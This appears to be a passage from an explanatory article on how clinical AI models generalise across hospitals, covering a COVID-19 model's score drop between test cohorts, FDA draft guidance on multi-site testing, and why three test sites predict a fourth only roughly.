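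A lower score on a second test at the same hospital does not prove that the hospital changed. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examined a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a second group of patients from the University of Chicago. The two groups overlapped in time, and earlier work had found no explanation in age, sex, severity, equipment or dates. When the researchers retrained the model on 200 resampled versions of its training data, its AUROC averaged 0.71 on the original test set and 0.66 on the second group. They concluded that the original 0.76 may have come from a lucky split of the data. That would explain about half of the drop, and the cause of the remaining 0.05 is unknown.

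### Regulatory guidance

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what developers should submit when seeking to market an AI-enabled medical device. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and that a single test site is generally not enough to show that the data represent the intended patients. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. It also asks for confidence intervals and for results broken down by site and equipment, and warns that confounders present in both development and test data are particularly hard to detect.

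These recommendations are not legal requirements, and they were still in draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finishing them a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

Testing at three sites is clearly better than testing at one, but it supports only a rough prediction for a fourth. If a classifier scored 85%, 88% and 91% at three sites, the standard deviation would be only 3 points, yet the 95% prediction interval for a fourth site would run from about 73% to the maximum of 100%. A hospital that needs at least 80% accuracy would still have to test the classifier on its own patients.
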